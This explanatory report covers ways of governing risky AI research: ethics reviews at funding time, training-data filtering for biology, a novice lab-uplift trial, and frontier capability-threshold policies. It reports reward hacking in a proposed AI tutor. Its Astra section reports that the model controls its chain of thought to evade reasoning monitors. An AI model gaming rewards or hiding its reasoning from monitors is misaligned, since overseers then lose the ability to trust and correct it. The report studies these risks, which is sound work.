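American universities have long had institutional review boards, which protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board may therefore ask how a team will look after volunteers in a laboratory, but not how an employer might later use the team's invention. Many AI projects have no human participants and never come before a board.

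Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how they tried to fill this gap with Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. They chose funding as the point to intervene because researchers need money and have not yet settled on their data, models and partners. A university institute that funds AI research agreed to the following procedure:

1. Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
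2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and forwards the proposals it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The researchers receive the comments but not the score.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks other teams for a response.
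5. The panel's chairs and these teams exchange messages, or meet, until they agree on a plan. If they cannot agree, the panel may recommend against funding.
6. The institute receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and releases the money.

The requirement to describe a design decision came about because researchers' early statements often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, much as some NeurIPS authors had done. Under the revised instructions, researchers had to explain what they would do about the risk.

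One proposal concerned AI tutors for schools. The panel noticed that a tutor rewarded for keeping students enrolled might learn to focus on those least likely to drop out and neglect those who most needed help. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of reward hacking in 2016, and the panel raised it before anyone had trained the system. The researchers replied that solving this problem was one of the project's goals, and promised to work with experts on educational equity. The panel also asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers, so the researchers committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present.

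Another team wanted to detect stress at work with sensors. The team recognised that oppressive employers or governments might use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its data, but not what would happen once a company sold the sensors. The researchers eventually agreed to explain the privacy features of their design, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer who ignored the advice.

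The panel was more lenient with a project that used AI to interpret remote-sensing images of the Earth. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states might use such models for surveillance, but considered the added risk small because these states could already collect the necessary data. Panel members objected that this was an assumption and that naming a misuse does not prevent it. They still cleared the project without requiring a reply.

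### The first year's results

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) at least once, and eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 of the projects. Of the respondents, 58% reported that the review had influenced their research design, and all were willing to go through it again. In 26 of the 35 projects, panel members had raised an ethical issue missing from the researchers' own statement, most often harm to particular groups. Teams were better at foreseeing misuse than such harm, and ten had mentioned misuse without help.

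Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change, and one of these was considering making privacy the main subject of a project that had started as a study of buildings and well-being. Six expected the review to affect their later work, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher thought the panel's comments could have changed the project, but had collected the data they concerned before the review.

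The 58% figure is weak evidence that the review prevents harm. It reflects what researchers believed about their own projects, and some of them had applied to this programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. If the review had influenced none of the projects whose researchers did not respond, the share would fall to about 38%. There was no comparison group of similar projects without a review, so we don't know how many designs would have changed anyway. No one measured whether the changes made an accident or misuse less likely. However, the survey left out the large grants, all of which the panel had sent back, so it may have missed some of the review's effect.

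| | NeurIPS statement (2020) | Stanford review (first year) |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers wrote | On submitting a paper | On applying for a grant |
| Number examined | 1,898 papers | 41 proposals |
| What they described | Good and bad effects | Risks, and design decisions to reduce them |
| Who responded | Peer reviewers, plus ethics experts for flagged papers | At least two panel members for each proposal |
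| What depended on it | Meeting a condition of publication | Release of the grant |

Stanford's researchers seem to have engaged more deeply, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute this entirely to early timing. The Stanford researchers had funding at stake and knew that somebody would read their statements. One engineer recalled that the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. A conference could also have someone read its authors' statements, though this would take far more resources. Bernstein and colleagues expected that even growth to a few hundred proposals would require staff or junior researchers to sort them first.

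The panel supported every proposal, which could suggest that it approved whatever came before it, although at least one member had wanted to veto several projects. Most of the researchers interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject a seriously unethical proposal, but several wanted it to do so only after a real attempt to find a solution. Others, mainly engineers, worried that fear of possible harm would stop people from studying important questions. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a researcher who disagrees with the panel can look for funding elsewhere. This option protects academic freedom, but it also lets a determined team avoid the review.

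Companies that build the most capable models don't apply for university grants, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a similar review before giving its researchers something else they need, such as permission to hire staff. Computing time for a large training run would be another good choice, because no team can train a leading model without it.

### Partnership on AI's recommendations and their possible side effects

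Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) grew out of two years of meetings the coalition held after GPT-2's staged release. It contains six recommendations for different groups in the research community.

Individual researchers should:

1. report what their work adds, why they did it, how much computing power it took and what its downstream consequences might be once others use or build on it;
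2. make such consequences a normal subject of discussion.

Research leaders should:

3. review possible consequences earlier, including when ideas first take shape;
4. commend people who identify harmful ones.

Conferences and journals should:

5. have peer reviewers judge how well researchers have considered the consequences;
6. set up a separate process to decide what to do about papers with serious risks.

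The third recommendation addresses the main fault of the NeurIPS statements. Partnership on AI argues that a team that considers misuse at the start can still change its plans, so conferences should rarely need to withhold a finished paper. It suggests that leaders start with a simple step, such as asking their researchers about consequences, and reserve a more thorough review for high-stakes applications or large advances.

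Partnership on AI's last two recommendations separate judging how well a paper discusses harm from deciding what to do about that harm. If reviewers rejected papers because of the dangers researchers described, researchers would learn to describe fewer of them. Under the proposal, a thorough account of a serious danger would count in a paper's favour, and a different group of experts would then consider whether to remove details, release the work in stages or limit access to the code.

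Partnership on AI acknowledged several ways its own advice could go wrong. Researchers who complete a review may feel falsely secure and stop looking for dangers they missed. If the rules are slow or vague, people may treat them as a formality and come to resent better measures too. A company may write at length about minor risks to draw attention away from those of its main business. Researchers may also understate their contribution, because a larger one calls for a longer discussion. A detailed account of possible misuse could give criminals a plan to follow.

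The evidence from NeurIPS and Stanford supports some of these fears. The shortest impact statements look like box-ticking, and early Stanford applicants did minimise their risks. One Stanford researcher described the final exchange with the panel as "busy work" that was never going to change the design. None of the evidence shows that a published statement helped a criminal, but criminals would have little reason to disclose such help.

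### The X-Risk Sheet

Neither experiment provided a method for finding risks, and several researchers at Stanford asked for one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers the X-Risk Sheet, a tool to help researchers examine how a paper on AI safety relates to existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential.

The ideas behind the sheet come from hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could fail that engineers carry out before operating dangerous machinery. Hendrycks and Mazeika begin with a simple decomposition:

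Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, reduce exposure by building far from towns, and reduce vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact, so the equation should not be expected to produce a precise number. It is more useful as a prompt, because a team that has thought only about making its model less dangerous may notice that it could also limit who is exposed to the model.

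Hendrycks and Mazeika also measure reliability in "nines". If a system works with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. By this measure, OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text had 1.3 nines, while OpenAI's staff wanted three or four.

The sheet's designers do not expect every paper to prevent a particular accident. Accidents in complex systems usually have several interacting causes, including commercial pressure, poor monitoring and an organisation's attitude to safety. A researcher may therefore explain, for example, how a paper makes safety features cheaper and so more likely to be adopted. This gives basic researchers something sensible to write about, but it also makes vague claims easier, since almost anyone can argue that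 their work will improve attitudes to safety.

### Rewriting a generic impact statement

Partnership on AI advises researchers to focus on the marginal capability increase, meaning what people can do with the new work that they could not do before. For risks that all similar research shares, researchers can refer readers to an earlier discussion. This advice would have improved many of the impact statements from 2020.

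Suppose a team has developed a program that copies a person's voice. Existing programs need half an hour of recordings, but the new one needs only ten seconds. The team writes:

> Our method advances speech synthesis and could benefit many people, including those with disabilities. As with any generative technology, malicious actors could misuse it. We encourage responsible use.

Every sentence is true, and every sentence would be equally true of a hundred other papers. A more useful version would be:

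> Our method copies a voice from ten seconds of speech instead of thirty minutes. This matters most to telephone fraudsters, who can take ten seconds from a voicemail greeting but can rarely get thirty minutes. Our program therefore asks the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, and copies the voice only if it matches the one in the recording. We offer the program as an online service and do not publish the code, because users could remove this check.

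This version names the added capability, the people most likely to abuse it and a change to the design. It leaves out intelligence agencies, which can usually gather long recordings and so gain less from the new method. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, the check reduces exposure, because fraudsters can no longer use the service on someone who has not consented. Banks could reduce vulnerability by no longer accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity.

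A patient who expects to lose the ability to speak can read the sentence aloud, but the check would exclude patients who have already lost it and may have only a few seconds of old video to offer. The team would have to consider these patients, and could let a hospital vouch for them. The check also would not prevent all misuse, because other researchers can read the paper and build a version without it.

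If a panel had raised the same question before funding, the team would have had more to decide than how to release a finished method. Patients who are about to lose their voice can often record for half an hour, so the team might have worked on copying voices better from long recordings, which would help these patients but be much less useful to fraudsters. It could also have decided that patients who had already lost their voice needed the ten-second method enough to justify the risk.

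### How to test whether prompts and reviews work

The evidence so far cannot separate the effect of a good prompt from the effect of asking people who already care. A controlled trial could. An organiser would randomly assign each paper or proposal either a general question about impact or a structured one that asks what capability the work adds, who is likely to misuse it and what design change the team could make. Readers would then score the answers without knowing which question each team had received.

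A conference is large enough for such a trial. In the 2020 statements, 24% indicated who should act on a recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ = 0.24 to *p*₂ = 0.34, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 320 papers

A comparison between two groups drawn from Stanford's 35 seed grants could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 24% to about 67%. NeurIPS publishes far more than 35 papers, and its organisers already run randomised experiments on peer review.

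Better answers would not prove that fewer people came to harm. To show that, researchers would have to follow the projects for several years, record which designs changed, and compare the dangers each team had named with what people later did with its work.

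## Models for chemistry and biology: finding the misuse first and leaving out dangerous data

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how people could misuse its kind of AI. The company's scientists had never considered the question. When they tried to answer it, they found that they could make their own software propose highly toxic molecules instead of medicines. Other researchers have since tried to prevent misuse by removing hazardous material from the data before they train a model.

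### A drug company examines its own software

Switzerland started the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference series in 2014. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, its purpose is to assess whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The company's scientists worked almost entirely on computers and thought concerns about misuse applied to people who handle dangerous substances. They had not thought about misuse even during their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins.

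In 2020, the year the company was invited, NeurIPS asked thousands of researchers a similar question, and most answered it in a few sentences at the end of a finished paper. The Swiss organisers knew a good deal about weapons, asked about one technology, and expected a whole talk.

The company's software normally avoids molecules likely to be toxic. For the exercise, the scientists made it favour toxicity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules within hours, including a known chemical weapon and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones was only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, therefore treats the exercise as evidence of how easily people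 can redirect such software, but not of how dangerous the new molecules are.

The result made Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina uncomfortable, and they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line by running the program at all. They decided not to narrow down the candidates or test any. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that once they could demonstrate a potential threat, they had an obligation not to take it further.

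The team still had to decide how much to publish. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the conference organisers reviewed and approved the article before the team submitted it to a journal. The team had already cut some details, and the editor and reviewers, who could see the full method, cut more. Several outsiders with no stake in the company's reputation therefore helped decide what to withhold, whereas OpenAI had made that decision alone for GPT-2. The general idea was too simple to hide, so the article served mainly as a warning.

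The team recommended that funders and review boards ask applicants for impact statements, and that universities teach computing students about misuse early in their training. It also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who tries to develop toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. Developers could offer their models through an online service and release code and data only on request. Ekins later added that researchers should weigh benefits against risks before they start, and ask whether they should do the work at all. He asks whether his own exercise should have happened, even though it drew attention to dual use.

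Critics doubted that the exercise revealed much of a threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into practice, and that regulation could be premature. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a strong point, because a longer list of candidates is of little use to an attacker who cannot make the ones already known. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. The exercise is good evidence that a well-directed question can reveal a misuse that experienced scientists have missed, but much weaker evidence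 about how many people could carry out that misuse.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could hardly have deleted what its software had learned about toxicity, because the company needed it to keep drugs safe. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers how far chemists could still restrict such data. Developers of general chatbots have an easier choice, because a chatbot can handle most tasks without detailed knowledge of dangerous biology.

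Developers often let a model learn whatever its training text contains and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and if its weights are public, users can train the refusals away. Developers who filter out dangerous data first are trying to keep the model from ever learning it. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that developers have to filter the data before training, and that adding safeguards to a finished model takes more resources.

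O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this precaution on language models. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to cause concern and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model examines the rest. It has learned from labelled examples to distinguish hazardous documents from ordinary biology, and gives each document a score. The developers discard documents that score above a chosen limit.

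A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. A stricter, simpler version of the filter skips the second stage and discards everything the first stage flags, which was about 8% of the documents. The team did not publish the material it removed because a ready-made collection might help someone misuse it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, about four and a half times as many as the full GPT-2 but few by current standards. The team then gave the models a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have earned 46% on the original exam, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer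 from the choices alone. It also used a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The tests included LAMBADA, on which OpenAI had reported GPT-2's progress. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

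To test how long the protection lasts, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on text about the subjects they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The team also tested harmless further training, since organisations often adapt public models to their own work. Training on encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled one of the added safeguards, while the effect of filtering remained. The protection is only partial, because the exam measured a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and people can recover some of what a filter removes, so the team recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

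Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic language from their training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that knowledge is easier to filter because a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents can keep the fact out of a model. A model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact, and it may need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid. If they are right, the success of a biology filter is little evidence that filtering would make a chatbot polite.

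### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of text. Biologists can use it to predict the effects of genetic changes and to design new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units in which DNA stores information. Arc Institute, the research organisation behind the model, said in its announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, that the data included more than 128,000 whole genomes and that the team was publishing the weights, code and data.

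Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model did poorly on tests involving viruses that infect humans as a result. ScienceBlog adds that it did no better than chance on some tasks with the excluded viruses. The exclusion did not destroy the model's general ability, since it could still help design viruses that kill bacteria, and 16 of these worked in the laboratory.

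| | O'Brien and colleagues' models | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Text | DNA sequences |
| What developers left out | Documents related to hazardous biology | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| How they chose it | By the content of each document | By the organisms that a virus infects |
| Evidence of lost ability | Chance-level results on the harder exam | Chance-level results on some viral tasks |
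| Evidence of retained ability | No observed loss in general tests | Working designs for viruses that kill bacteria |

Evo 2's developers could exclude a whole category of genomes without judging how dangerous each one was. This makes mistakes less likely, but it also removes a lot of harmless material. A scientist who studies a tomato virus loses much of the model's help, even though the developers were mainly worried about human disease. A text filter can be more selective, but it sometimes misjudges individual documents.

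Few developers of biological models take any such precaution. A survey that Hanke and colleagues cite found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 models. Many developers are academics, who have little money for tests and good reason to publish quickly. Hanke and colleagues therefore want universities, companies and funders to review the riskiest projects before anyone builds the model. A review would begin if the developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and propose safeguards. As a last resort, they could recommend against building the model.

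This proposal resembles Stanford's review but handles the Collingridge dilemma better, because developers of many biological models know the model's specific purpose from the start, whereas developers of a general chatbot often discover its abilities only after training. The argument is weaker for a broad model like Evo 2, where the training data may be the best early sign of its abilities. Hanke and colleagues also acknowledge that lead researchers would have to flag their own projects and may not do so if a review could cost them funding. Strict rules in one country could also send the work to another with less oversight.

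### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Dangerous information or proposals from a model do harm only if a person can act on them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with a chatbot's help. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them tasks chosen as a proxy for the skills needed to work with viruses. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

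The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant belonged to. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates is

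RR = (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio below 1 means that the AI group did worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

The uncertainty is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With the low rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

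After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. AI probably helped a little, although both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models had already beaten experts in written tests of biology, so developers who rely on such tests may overestimate what a novice can do with a model. Similarly, a lower score on the exam in *Deep Ignorance* means that a model knows less, but it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer attackers would succeed.

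These findings don't settle how much risk later models pose. The trial's participants often received wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. People are also becoming more practised at using chatbots, and developers are connecting chatbots to specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They studied novices, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests that people with some skill have the most to gain. A trained biologist can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question. On the other hand, the trial's participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which a real novice would have to do alone.

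The trial's timing shows how hard it is to base early precautions on such evidence. The researchers finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer has to decide on a filter before training, when there is no model to give to volunteers. Companies have quicker tests for finished models and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. But when deciding on a filter, they can only extrapolate from earlier models. Since filtering adds little to the cost of training, even a modest risk could justify it, provided legitimate users do not lose much.

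### What medical research could lose

Medical researchers could lose a good deal when developers leave out dangerous data. A model that predicts how a virus may escape immunity could help someone make an outbreak worse, but it could also help vaccine designers prepare for the next variant. *Deep Ignorance* describes a way to reduce this loss. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers can keep the hazardous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. This would not work for a model with public weights, because the company cannot check who is using a copy.

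Several proposals from 2026 apply the same idea to the data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on certain biological data, similar to those on sensitive health records. The main proposal would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level and remain open to everyone. Higher levels would place stricter limits on data that is more likely to give a model dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to apply to newly created data before AI developers in general can obtain it.

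One recommendation is to keep the most sensitive data in trusted research environments. An approved scientist sends a program to a secure computer, the program analyses the data there, and staff check the results before releasing them, so the scientist never receives a copy of the data. Health researchers in England already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. However, these systems have mostly handled ordinary analysis, and training a large model inside one would need much more computing power.

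*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, that would grade access to biological AI tools by risk. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) is equally concerned that scientists cannot use some biological data and that criminals might misuse some. He notes that American biological data are held in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes managed access as part of a more modern system. If a government standardised the data and restricted a small part of them, many researchers might have better access than they do now.

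Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their levels are provisional. They assume that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models already make useful predictions from sequences. Scientists would have to test which kinds of data give a model dangerous abilities, for example by training versions with and without them. Otherwise a government might restrict data that vaccine researchers need without making misuse any harder.

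In *Virologist Opinions*, some experts on the governance of virology research warn that poorly designed rules could stifle the benefits of AI without meaningfully reducing biological risk. They add that people may overestimate the risk if they consider only what misuse is possible in theory. The small effect in Hong and colleagues' trial gives their warning some support, at least for novices using chatbots in 2025. The trial did not examine specialised models like Evo 2, so it has less bearing on them.

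In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a writer at the University of Virginia who admires the data-level scheme asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and researchers may need the data before then. Officials would also have reason to hesitate because nobody can recall data once they are online, and delay at that moment could cause the most deaths. Before making any restriction compulsory, governments could find out how long approval takes by rehearsing an outbreak with the vaccine researchers who would need the data.

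## Capability thresholds: deciding in advance which abilities require safeguards

A developer can leave virology out of a chatbot's training data, but it can hardly leave out programming, because many customers pay for it. A model that can repair flaws in software can also find flaws to attack. For abilities like this, AI companies have policies based on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI applied the highest level of its policy for the first time in September 2026, to a model called GPT-6 Astra.

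### How a threshold policy works

The developer starts from the harm and works backwards. For cyberattacks, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Describe a route to severe harm. An attacker might use a model to break into the computers that control a power grid.
2. Name the ability this route needs. The attacker needs zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's maker.
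3. Test for that ability. Staff give the model some well-protected software and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw without help.
4. Tie the result to safeguards. If the model succeeds, the developer restricts who can use this ability and guards the weights against theft.

No company can do this for every conceivable harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

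- It is plausible, meaning that staff can trace how a frontier model would lead to the harm.
- It is measurable, because tests can closely follow the ability involved.
- It is severe. OpenAI sets this at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is "net new", so people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
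- It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three kinds of ability met these criteria in 2025: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computers, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines two levels for each. These are the levels for cybersecurity:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous | The model opens a new route with no ready precedent |
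| Ability in cybersecurity | Automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically | Developing zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| When safeguards must be ready | Before release | During development too, whatever the plans for release |

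(A hardened system is one with extra protections against intruders.)

OpenAI also requires some protection for models at the High level during development, mainly against theft of the weights. But the Critical level matters most at the research stage, because a model at that level could do severe harm before release. An intruder could steal it, or the model could attack other computers during a test.

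In 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them, and it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached that level. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized this gap, saying the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Astra, from first warning to release

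On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests on the unreleased Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, the company introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and began to monitor Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

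OpenAI wrote on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the threshold. It was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had hoped to finish its rules for Critical models before it had one, but did not finish them in time.

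OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Part of its evidence came from ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. Astra scored 100%, but some of these flaws may have been in its training data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published one. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

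In another assessment, OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

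Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while its published account describes full success against one browser and one operating system, so a strict reader could have placed Astra just below the threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That seems right, because a false alarm would hinder some useful work, whereas missing a dangerous capability could give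 any customer a tool for breaking into hospitals or banks.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most dangerous functions. In the company's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real. Astra completed 92% with the settings for Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security specialists. OpenAI initially limited this programme to a small group of testers. The company warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and block it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

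Another safeguard is software that reads Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and can stop actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less incriminating information there. When the UK government's AI Security Institute told the models to follow a constraint on their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Most of the evasion OpenAI observed occurred when its staff had asked for it. In one such test, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack on a planted target. But a threshold policy relies on safeguards keeping up with ability, and this one became less reliable as the model improved.

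### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

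The argument from competition has some force, because the world may be no safer if one company stops and a less careful rival builds an equally capable model a few months later. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out about publishing research. The exception also applies most often in a close race, when companies without a significant lead are tempted to hurry.

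OpenAI's policy has an exception of this kind too, with more conditions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

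Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is built around "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, notes that the company also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced groups. Like its competitors, Google DeepMind takes rivals into account, and it may judge that its own release adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

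Google differs from OpenAI mainly in what it requires before release. When a Google model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as cyberattacks, the company must protect the weights, but it needs measures against misuse only for external release, not for further training or internal use. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal deployment, but not further development. This approach makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but it leaves more of a gap if the model itself might do damage during a test. That was one of the two dangers OpenAI had to address while it was still developing Astra.

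### Why a passing score needs a safety margin

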